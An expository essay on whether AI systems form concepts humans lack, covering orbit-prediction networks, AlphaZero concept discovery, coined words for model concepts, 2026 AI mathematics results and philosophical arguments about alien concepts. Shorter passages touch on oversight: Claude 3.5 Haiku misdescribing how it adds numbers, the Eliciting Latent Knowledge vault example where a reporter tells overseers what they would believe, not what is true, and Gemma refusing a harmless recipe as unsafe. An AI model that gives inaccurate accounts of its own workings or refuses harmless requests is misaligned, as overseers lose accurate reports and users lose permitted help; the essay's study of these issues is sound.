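The network had evidently not learned Newton's theory, but the five formulas don't suggest that it had another theory either. It behaved as if it had a collection of rules that each worked in some cases. Results from networks trained on the board game Othello may explain why. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed boards still had the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal, since that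 was all they had needed to predict.

### Tokens, position and order

Design choices may also have kept the orbit network from finding Newton's law. Language models receive text as *tokens*, pieces of words that a program selects because they occur often in human writing. Vafa and colleagues similarly cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The network therefore cannot distinguish positions within an interval. Every token also starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that intervals 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours.

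Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit network had learned this order only roughly. A probe of its token embeddings explained about 86% of the variation in position. In simpler experiments, a network with twice as many tokens needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and were trained with added noise to keep small errors from building up, made more accurate predictions than networks that used tokens.

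These networks still didn't tend to use Newton's method, apparently because their input covered so much of the past. If a planet's position along one axis was 10 and is now 9, it would reach 8 next if nothing pulled on it. If the sun's pull moves it another 0.1 in the same direction, it will reach 7.9. Newton's method therefore needs only the last two positions and the force. A transformer normally receives a much longer history, so it can fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve.

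Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict orbits from either the previous 100 positions or the previous two. Probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well from the networks given 100 positions, while the reverse was true for those given two. The networks given 100 also predicted more accurately, so a designer who cared only about prediction would have ended up with a network that encoded Kepler's ellipse better than the force.

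Limiting how far back a network's input goes rules out some representations, because nothing earlier can affect the answer. Other assumptions about position and order usually have a weaker effect. For example, many image networks process neighbouring pixels together, which makes local patterns easier to learn but doesn't prevent later layers from combining distant ones. Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew Newton's law, so their results don't show that a machine would find it without such help. The researchers also relied on probes and didn't repeat Vafa's test with new tasks.

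### Training on human approval

Developers usually train chatbots further on human judgments of their answers. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r_B* − *r_A*))

If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, people should prefer *A* about 73% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

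This process scores only the answers, so two models that give the same answers by different internal methods receive the same score. It therefore doesn't directly forbid any representation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school but used a different one. Rewarding answers that judges approve of can still make unfamiliar concepts less likely to appear in them. If judges couldn't follow a correct explanation, they might prefer a worse one in familiar terms, and training would then favour that one.

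### The argument from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who work on systems that learn by trial and error, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human data limits what AI systems can achieve. A system that imitates people can become as competent as they are, but new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people have written down. Human judges also can't reward a strategy whose value they fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton therefore want systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They count a person's report of how a cake tastes as experience of this kind, whereas someone who only reads the recipe may wrongly reject it.

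David Silver and Richard Sutton point out that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To improve on those explanations, either system would have had to make predictions, test them and learn from the results. Their main example from mathematics is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more, while a program checked which were valid.

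Human data may limit AI systems less strictly than this suggests. Text records the results of experiments as well as people's opinions, and a model that reliably predicted those results would represent something the experimenters had to run experiments to find out. Predicting what people write can therefore require more knowledge than any of the writers had.

Human influence remains when a system learns from experience, because people still choose its surroundings, possible actions and goal. AlphaProof, for example, had to write its proofs in a formal language that people designed. Most such systems also begin with human data, which affects what they try. If a model would try a new strategy only once in a billion attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of trying it in a million attempts, and it can't be rewarded for something it never does. Silver and Sutton could reply that a system may reach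 an unfamiliar strategy through many small improvements, each of which earns some reward.

Learning without human descriptions also doesn't guarantee better concepts. The orbit network learned from positions alone and ended up with a patchwork of rules. But it couldn't push a planet to see what would happen, so it is a poor test of learning by action. A system that acts but pursues one narrow goal might still ignore every distinction that doesn't affect its reward, as the interface theory predicts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems that move away from human data and ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Board games test their argument more directly, because programs have learned to play chess better than any person without training on human games.

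## Have AI systems formed concepts that people lacked?

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. A program can also win by calculating further ahead, so AlphaZero's strength doesn't prove that it has concepts people lack. Researchers have therefore looked inside AlphaZero, first for human chess concepts and then for concepts missing from human play.

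### Human concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will probably win. A search procedure then explores sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes to read human concepts from AlphaZero's network. They wrote each concept as a function a computer can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Many came from Stockfish, a chess program that evaluated positions using rules written by people. The probes predicted many concepts well from the trained network but poorly from the raw position or an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned these concepts during training.

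The researchers also estimated how much AlphaZero values each piece by predicting its evaluations from the difference in the two sides' piece counts. After about 128,000 training steps, the values were close to those that chess teachers give beginners. Because AlphaZero was trained without human games, this result is better evidence that different learners arrive at the same categories than agreement between networks trained on human text.

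AlphaZero's concepts only partly resemble human ones. Experts consider two replies to one common opening about equally good, but two training runs of AlphaZero strongly preferred the first and two others the second, so training the same system again can produce different preferences. The probe for Stockfish's measure of threats also became less accurate late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. When McGrath and colleagues broke the network's activity down into recurring patterns, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The unexplained patterns might be new concepts, or familiar ones that the method failed to separate.

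### Searching for what human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for new concepts without starting from human labels. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had explored but not chosen.

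They assumed that AlphaZero chose its line because of some concept, and that a weighted sum of the network's activity could detect it. If *z*⁺ is the activity at one step of the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected line, the weights *v* must satisfy:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Suppose a layer has three units, with activity (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the chosen line and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give sums of 0.9 and 0.4, so the first unit alone separates the two lines. The researchers required the chosen line to have the higher sum at every step and against several rejected lines, and favoured solutions in which most weights were zero. They also looked for concepts that AlphaZero avoided, by requiring the rejected lines to have the higher sum.

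Most of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts whose results they report, it learned much faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

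The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then checked which set produced activity that better reconstructed each concept's weights. They kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 initial candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

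The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so it can show that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play, but not that people lack the concept. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play, or avoid a line because nobody could calculate it safely at the board.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The surviving concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues taught them through puzzles. The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's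 move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error seems too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and the reported rises and falls therefore imply an error of at least 0.3. The players probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

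The paper also describes no control group for the grandmasters, who may have learned only that the best moves in these puzzles tend to be slow and surprising. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players routinely look for such moves anyway. For the earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers did make a fair comparison by also training it on random positions. Other grandmasters could settle the question by studying AlphaZero's lines for random positions and then taking the same final test.

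### A new concept or a new combination?

The paper illustrates one concept with two puzzles. In the first, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the diagonal, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and planned to retreat it to the grandmaster's square afterwards. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that, in one line, White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn advance that exposed White's own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

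Chess players have names for everything in these plans, including provoked weaknesses and long-term sacrifices. Schut and colleagues say the new part is how AlphaZero combines them, though they acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but warn that this description may be incomplete.

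The experiment can't show whether this is an unnamed concept or a new one that people can learn, because the players saw examples but never received a description. Scores fell on some concepts, but this is weak evidence that people can't grasp them, because four puzzles are very little practice.

A better-known example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. But a single move is evidence of a new concept only if it belongs to a pattern that the program recognises in many positions. AlphaGo had also begun its training on human games, so the move may have been an unusual use of a familiar idea.

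### Words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes giving machine concepts new words. If researchers find a unit that responds to cheerful text and call it a "sentiment" unit, they may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the unit may track something else. It would also be easier to use in a sentence than a paragraph of description.

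One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. Each training example is a request containing the word, with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts the embedding so that the word makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The rest of the model stays the same, so the word has no effect unless someone uses it.

In one experiment, researchers used a new word to get more varied answers from Google's Gemma model. Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the word to the request made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word helped it write answers of a requested length.

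Those two words taught human concepts to a machine, and a third was meant to teach a machine's concept to people. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained the third word to favour the answers with the highest ratings. They then used the word to ask for answers that were extremely "good" in Gemma's sense, and for answers that were extremely *not* good. Gemma gave these average ratings of 3.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. The word had never appeared with "not" in training, so Gemma could combine it with ordinary language.

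This third word is the only one that could stand for a concept people lacked. People can already define it as "what Gemma rates highly", so at most it stands for a concept they hadn't named. But they can't use that definition to predict which answers Gemma will rate highly.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, but argue that long descriptions make communication too cumbersome. If all machine concepts can be described this way, people lack only names for them, and new words are a convenience. The claim in their title requires concepts that descriptions can't convey, and none of their three experiments provides one.

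In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words. One model said that a word trained on incorrect answers meant a lack of complete or meaningful answers. The researchers tested such explanations by putting them in place of the word and checking whether the model's answers changed in the same way. When they do, the explanation serves as a definition, so the concept lacked only a name. Some explanations contained ordinary words that changed the model's behaviour as intended, even though people would see no link between the words' meanings and that behaviour. A familiar word may therefore have associations for a model that people don't know about.

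A model can't always put its internal activity into words. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a Claude model's internal activity associated with a concept, added that activity back during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. All of these concepts already had names in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could report a concept without a name.

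### Predicting new cases

A practical way to test whether people understand a machine's concept is to have them predict how the machine will classify new cases. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed such a test for explanations of AI systems, in which people use an explanation to predict a system's output for a given input. For example, someone who understood Gemma's concept of a good answer could predict which of two answers Gemma would rate higher.

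The chess study came close to this, since the players had to find AlphaZero's move in new positions. But every position illustrated the concept being tested, so the players didn't have to recognise when it applied. A player might also find the right move by calculation without having the concept, or recognise the concept but miscalculate. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

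A better test would have players sort positions that illustrate the concept from similar ones that don't. A player who guessed would get at least 15 of 20 positions right only about 2% of the time. One group could receive a written definition and another only examples. If the first group did well, people had merely lacked a name for the concept. If only the second group did well, that would suggest the concept was new but learnable, although someone might still find a better definition.

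The positions would need to be chosen carefully, because someone might predict most of Gemma's ratings just by noticing that it rates enthusiastic answers highly. The test should therefore include cases where this simpler rule fails, such as an enthusiastic answer that Gemma rates poorly.

Models might also teach their own concepts. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that could hold a conversation, find out what a player already understood, and choose puzzles just beyond that level. They acknowledge that such lessons would be hard to evaluate, because each conversation depends on the learner's replies. But learners could at least all take the same test afterwards, in which they sort new cases.

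### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics seems a promising place to look for new concepts, because progress there has often depended on them. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. A mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credited AI with original and ingenious ideas. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman said he had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

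Later judgements were more mixed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. OpenAI said each one solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Those two look more like new combinations of known ideas than new concepts.

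On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, also from an unreleased model, that cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

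That is a judgement about the importance of the result. The result itself can be stated entirely in terms that mathematicians have used since the 19th century, so any new concept would have to be in the proof. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* complain that the solutions have not produced new fields of understanding. Some researchers also found nonsensical explanations, and results that others had already obtained. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The paper may have relied on unfamiliar concepts, but bad writing is a simpler explanation. None of these judgements identifies a concept that mathematicians previously lacked.

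Much of the work still needs checking, so it is too early for a firm verdict. Tom's Hardware reports that about 300 of the results have proofs that a computer can verify, mostly using a program called Lean. Such a check can establish that a result follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians must still decide whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the result matters. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

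Lean accepts a new term only if its author defines it using earlier ones, so any concept that the formal proofs introduce is at most an unnamed one. But people can have a concept's definition without knowing how to use it. A mathematician could check every line of a proof and have no idea why the method works or which other problems it might solve. Predicting those problems would be a good test of understanding here too.

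The model may have found its proofs using concepts that don't appear in them. Outsiders have no access to the model's internal activity, so they can't investigate this with the methods Schut and colleagues used. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that these are abridged and cover only 10 of the 372 groups.

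### Why translation matters for oversight

People who oversee AI systems need to know what those systems represent, especially when the results are hard to check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each action it could take. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks normal, but the system's internal activity may still represent the theft.

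The owners could train a *reporter*, a second model that reads this activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they believe they know the answer. A reporter could do well on these cases either by translating the system's own representation into human terms or by predicting what a person would believe after watching the video. The two kinds of reporter would give different answers when the owners were fooled, which is when an accurate report matters most. More training cases of the same kind would not help, because both reporters would get them right.

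A probe has the same weakness. If researchers train it on videos that people have labelled "diamond present", it may learn to detect whether the diamond *appears* to be present. A probe for a human concept also can't reveal a distinction that nobody thought to test. Even when Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents guarantees that a translation exists, training may not find it.

Asking the system directly helps only if it answers honestly and accurately, which Claude 3.5 Haiku did not do when it explained how it added numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their conversational approach is poorly suited to models that may be deceptive. They suggest altering a model's internal activity while it explains itself and comparing the explanation with the effect of the change. This might expose a false explanation, but researchers would have to know which activity to alter.

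Searching without labels, as in the chess study, could reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which makes sense for choosing chess lessons. But people checking a system's safety would also have to examine the discarded concepts, because a dangerous distinction might be hard to teach.

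## Could there be concepts that no human could grasp?

Teaching experiments can't show that a concept is beyond all humans, because a better teacher might still succeed. The case that such concepts exist therefore has to rest largely on argument. Kant made a related claim about space, and the later history of geometry is the best-known test of this kind of claim.

### Kant and non-Euclidean geometry

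Kant thought Euclid's geometry described the only space humans can intuit. Euclid assumed, in effect, that if a point lies beside a straight line, exactly one line through the point never meets the original line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry*, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently worked out a geometry in which many lines through the point never meet the original line. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described spaces with any number of dimensions, whose curvature can vary from place to place. Albert Einstein used Riemann's mathematics in general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time.

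Someone who thinks in Euclid's terms can learn a non-Euclidean geometry, as an example from Henri Poincaré shows. He imagined a disc that gets colder towards its edge, where everything shrinks as it cools. Suppose a rod at distance *r* from the centre, as a fraction of the disc's radius, has 1 − *r*² times its length at the centre. A creature that starts at the centre with a rod a hundredth of the radius long would lay it down about 55 times to get halfway to the edge, 147 times to get nine tenths of the way, and 265 times to get 99% of the way. It would never reach the edge, because it shrinks along with its rod. Its measurements would indicate an endless world in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. We can describe the same world in Euclid's terms, as a disc on which rods shrink.

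In an 1870 lecture, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that Kant was wrong about what people can picture. He held that imagining something one has never seen means working out what sensations it would cause, and he did this for a space like Bolyai's and Lobachevsky's. To a visitor from our world, the most distant objects there would at first appear to be only, say, a hundred feet away. As she walked towards them, they would expand, mostly in depth. Two lines that had looked parallel would spread apart as she followed them.

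A follower of Kant could reply that this describes how the space would look to someone who still sees it as Euclidean and learns by walking through it that she sees it wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Kant was writing about intuition. He could accept that non-Euclidean geometry is conceivable and deny only that anyone can visualise it. *Geometry and Arithmetic are Synthetic* even argues that the new geometries support Kant's claim that geometry doesn't follow from definitions and logic alone. If it did, denying Euclid's assumption about parallels would lead to a contradiction, which it doesn't.

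Kant meant two things by calling a principle *a priori*: that it is necessarily true for all time, and that it helps to define what counts as an object of knowledge. In 1920 Hans Reichenbach separated the two and kept only the second. On his view, physicists need some principles about rods and clocks before they can interpret a measurement, but they can replace those principles when they adopt a new theory. Friedman writes in *Kant and the Exact Sciences* that Kant's account of geometry is liable to seem "quaint at best and silly at worst" after the work of Reichenbach and others.

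Whatever Kant meant, people can think about and calculate with structures they may be unable to picture. This doesn't show that they can think about everything, because mathematicians defined the new geometries in terms they already had.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a wholly alien conceptual scheme makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers of languages that translate into each other share a conceptual scheme, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate at all.
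2. To make sense of such a language, we need some way to count it as a language without translating it.
3. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
4. A language can only organise things that it picks out, and if it picks out the things we do, we can translate some of it.
5. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
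6. We don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

Davidson illustrates the fourth step with a closet. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in it, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and not its contents.

The last step is the most doubtful. Davidson relies on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth to imply, for every sentence of a language, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." Anyone who states the theory in English therefore has to translate the German sentence. But this shows only that English speakers need a translation to say what would make that sentence true. They can suppose that a sentence is true without knowing what it means, as people do when they trust a theorem they can't follow.

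Davidson also considers a case in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers can't translate Plutonian. He argues that to know the Saturnians were translating anything, we would have to rely on our own translation of Saturnian, which we might start to doubt.

Davidson argues differently about partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". She may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or she may use the word differently. A listener who knows only which sentences she accepts must assume that most of her beliefs are true before working out what any of her words mean. The listener can then attribute the remaining oddities to her beliefs or to her concepts, and Davidson holds that no evidence could decide between the two.

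Davidson's argument rules out a thinker with whom we share nothing, but not one who has some concepts we could never grasp. He accepts that we can make sense of a local failure of translation when we can translate most of the rest. If we could translate everything that aliens said about weather and cooking but nothing in one branch of their science, that science might contain such concepts.

### People who permanently lack an ability

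In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can talk and have many true beliefs, but could never understand general relativity. One of them wonders whether there are truths none of them could understand. Davidson's argument implies that this idea makes no sense, but it is correct. Nagel adds that it would still be correct if nobody more capable existed, because the truths of physics don't depend on anyone understanding them. We may be in the same position.

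Davidson's defenders could say we understand Nagel's example only because we grasp both sides of it, which gives us the common ground Davidson asks for. But the people in the example don't grasp both sides, so the same suggestion would make sense to us but not to them. Davidson also says he will neglect possible asymmetries in translation, and Nagel's case is asymmetric because we can translate everything these people say, but they can't translate everything we say.

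Nagel's example shows that a community could have a limit it can't describe, but not that ordinary adults have one, since growing up might remove the last such limit.

### Arguments for and against human limits

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that humans are *epistemically bounded*, meaning that the structure of our minds restricts which truths we can discover. Any plausible theory of psychology gives the mind some inborn structure, and a structure that favours some thoughts will probably put others out of reach. Fodor also doubted that people can learn concepts they couldn't already build from inborn ones. If he was right, people can't grasp any concept that needs other building blocks. Carey's account of number weakens this second argument, because it describes children learning a concept their starting systems couldn't express. It doesn't affect the first, because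 that kind of learning may have limits too.

In 1989 Colin McGinn argued that humans can't grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property, as a rat's can't lead it to grasp what an electron is. He reasoned that people can't find the property that explains consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, or by observing the brain, which doesn't reveal consciousness. He added that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, so theorising about the brain wouldn't lead them to the missing concept either.

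The history of geometry makes that last step doubtful. Riemann's spaces are also extensions of familiar ones, yet they go far beyond anything people observe. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. His objection somewhat weakens McGinn's example but not the idea of closure in general, because we wouldn't notice the questions we can't ask.

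The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no concept is beyond human understanding. He starts from the universality of computers, which means that one general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that another can. A person with pencil and paper can do the same by following instructions. Deutsch holds that understanding is also a computation, and that people can create explanations of any kind. On this view, if an alien understood something that we didn't, we would lack only knowledge, speed or memory, and could in principle make up the difference.

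The claim about computation is sound in principle, but a person would need about 4,400 years to compute one token from a language model with 70 billion weights. Producing a token takes about 140 billion multiplications and additions, and this estimate assumes the person does one every second.

A person could also follow the steps without understanding them. John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating symbols. The man could answer perfectly without knowing what any of his answers were about. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this doesn't help Deutsch, because the question is whether the man himself could understand it.

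Deutsch's better reply is that the man's brain could run the program that produces understanding; he doesn't claim that everyone who follows a program understands it. But a universal computer can run any program only because someone can load it. A chess program doesn't learn to do accounts just because the laptop it runs on could also run accounting software. Similarly, a person's brain might be physically able to support a concept that she could never learn, starting from the mind she has.

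Following steps without understanding them can still lead to understanding. In Carey's account, children first learn to recite number words and later learn what they mean. People who practised an alien procedure might discover its purpose in the same way. Deutsch is probably right that no one can set a limit in advance on how far this could go, but this does not show that there is no limit.

### Facts that nobody could state

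In *Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics* (2016), Thomas Hofweber uses the way people talk about facts to consider whether there are facts that humans can't express. Comparison with other animals suggests that there are. A bee can't represent facts about the economy, and it would be surprising if humans were the first species able to represent everything.

Hofweber argues that this comparison is misleading if talk of facts isn't talk about a collection of things. On his view, "there is a fact that Anna knows and Ben doesn't" sums up a long list of alternatives: Anna knows that snow is white and Ben doesn't, or Anna knows that grass is green and Ben doesn't, and so on for every sentence of our language. "There is a fact that we can't express" would then be true only if one of our sentences expressed a fact that none of our sentences could express. That is impossible, so on this view we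 can express every fact.

His conclusion depends heavily on his account of ordinary talk about facts, which philosophers dispute. It may also be less comforting than it seems, because one of Nagel's people could use the same reasoning to conclude that every fact is expressible in their own language. That would be true in their sense of "fact", but they still couldn't understand relativity.

### Languages with alien structure

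A language could also differ from ours in the kinds of expression it contains. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* mentions a Jorge Luis Borges story with a language in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". That language is strange, but it still relies on verbs. *Three Kinds of Alienness* (Eklund, 2024) calls a language *alien* if its meanings have a kind of structure that no familiar language has.

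He compares two systems of logic. In propositional logic, a single letter stands for a whole sentence, such as "Socrates is mortal". Predicate logic adds names, predicates and ways of saying "all" and "some", which let us show why Socrates must be mortal if all humans are. Predicate logic is therefore alien relative to propositional logic, and there may be further possible additions that no familiar language contains.

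Eklund also imagines languages without any familiar kinds of expression. An explorer finds a community with successful science but no nouns, verbs or adjectives. Some of its members learn when to utter our sentences, but they can't believe that reality contains objects with properties, as those sentences require.

Convincing examples of such concepts are hard to give. If someone can explain an alien sentence in English, it may only be an unfamiliar way of saying something familiar, and if nobody can, a sceptic can doubt that it means anything. Mahant (2025), reviewing Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, describes a language in which all words are of one type and a sentence is a string such as "αβγ". English speakers might still paraphrase this as "α, β and γ stand in relation *R* to each other". Eklund agrees that unusual grammar isn't enough to make a language alien, and looks for the difference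 in what its sentences mean. Mahant points out that this makes alien languages difficult to identify, because people can observe words but not their contents.

Humans might still be able to grasp alien structure. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that fits none of our categories. We can stipulate that our word *F* refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund objects that *F* wouldn't represent the thing in the way "flurg" does. Richardson replies that we could also stipulate that *F* shares whatever aspects of the angels' logical form matter, but accepts that this may be impossible in practice.

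On Richardson's account, we might lack *direct understanding*, in which hearing a sentence is enough to believe or consider what it says. We could have only *indirect understanding*, which is knowing that the sentence means what it does. For example, a child can talk about a property of electrons by saying "spin is whatever physicists call spin", but she can't use the word to predict or explain anything.

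Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever raise similar questions about AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), where they discuss a program that assesses credit applications. Its label "high risk" may not mean what a bank clerk would mean by it. What people mean depends partly on their intentions and their contact with the things they name, whereas other facts might determine what a program's output means. Mahant mentions their more recent proposal that AI outputs may have contents that are alien in Eklund's sense. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* also treats AI systems as language users that may be very different from humans.

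Davidson's method gives a reason to doubt that chatbots have concepts no human could grasp. If we take a chatbot's English to mean what English usually means, most of what it says about lemons or the days of the week is true. Someone who proposes an alien meaning would need to show that it explains the chatbot's behaviour better. Alien meanings are more plausible for internal states that nobody trained to match a human word.

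### Defining a network's states and thinking with them

A network's internal states aren't sentences that it holds true, so Davidson's argument doesn't apply to them directly. Anyone with access to the network can also write down exactly how it produces each state, which people can't do with aliens. Each unit applies a simple formula to the activity of earlier units, starting from the original picture or text. "Inputs that raise this unit above 2" therefore has an exact definition in mathematics that people already know. Taken literally, this means that people can define every concept in the network, even those they have no name for.

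But that sets too low a standard for grasping a concept. Printed at a thousand numbers a page, 70 billion weights would fill 140,000 books of 500 pages each. Nobody could use such a definition to recognise new cases, draw conclusions or combine the concept with others, which is what having a concept involves. How far people can do these things depends on what the unit responds to:

| The unit responds to | Is there a short description? | Could a person think with it? |
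|---|---|---|
| Pictures of birds | Not an exact one, but examples are enough | Yes |
| Pictures in which an odd number of 500 chosen pixels are bright | Yes | Yes, though she would have to count |
| An arbitrary selection from a million pictures | No | No, but there is nothing to understand |
| A pattern that also holds in new pictures, but whose shortest description has a million terms | No | Perhaps not |

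The last row is the best candidate for an ungraspable concept. It differs from the arbitrary selection because a system that had it could predict something new. Nobody has shown that any network contains such a concept, and proving it would be very hard. The network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours also looked like a mass of weights until researchers found that it used trigonometry. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every pattern, so failing to find a simpler description doesn't prove that none exists.

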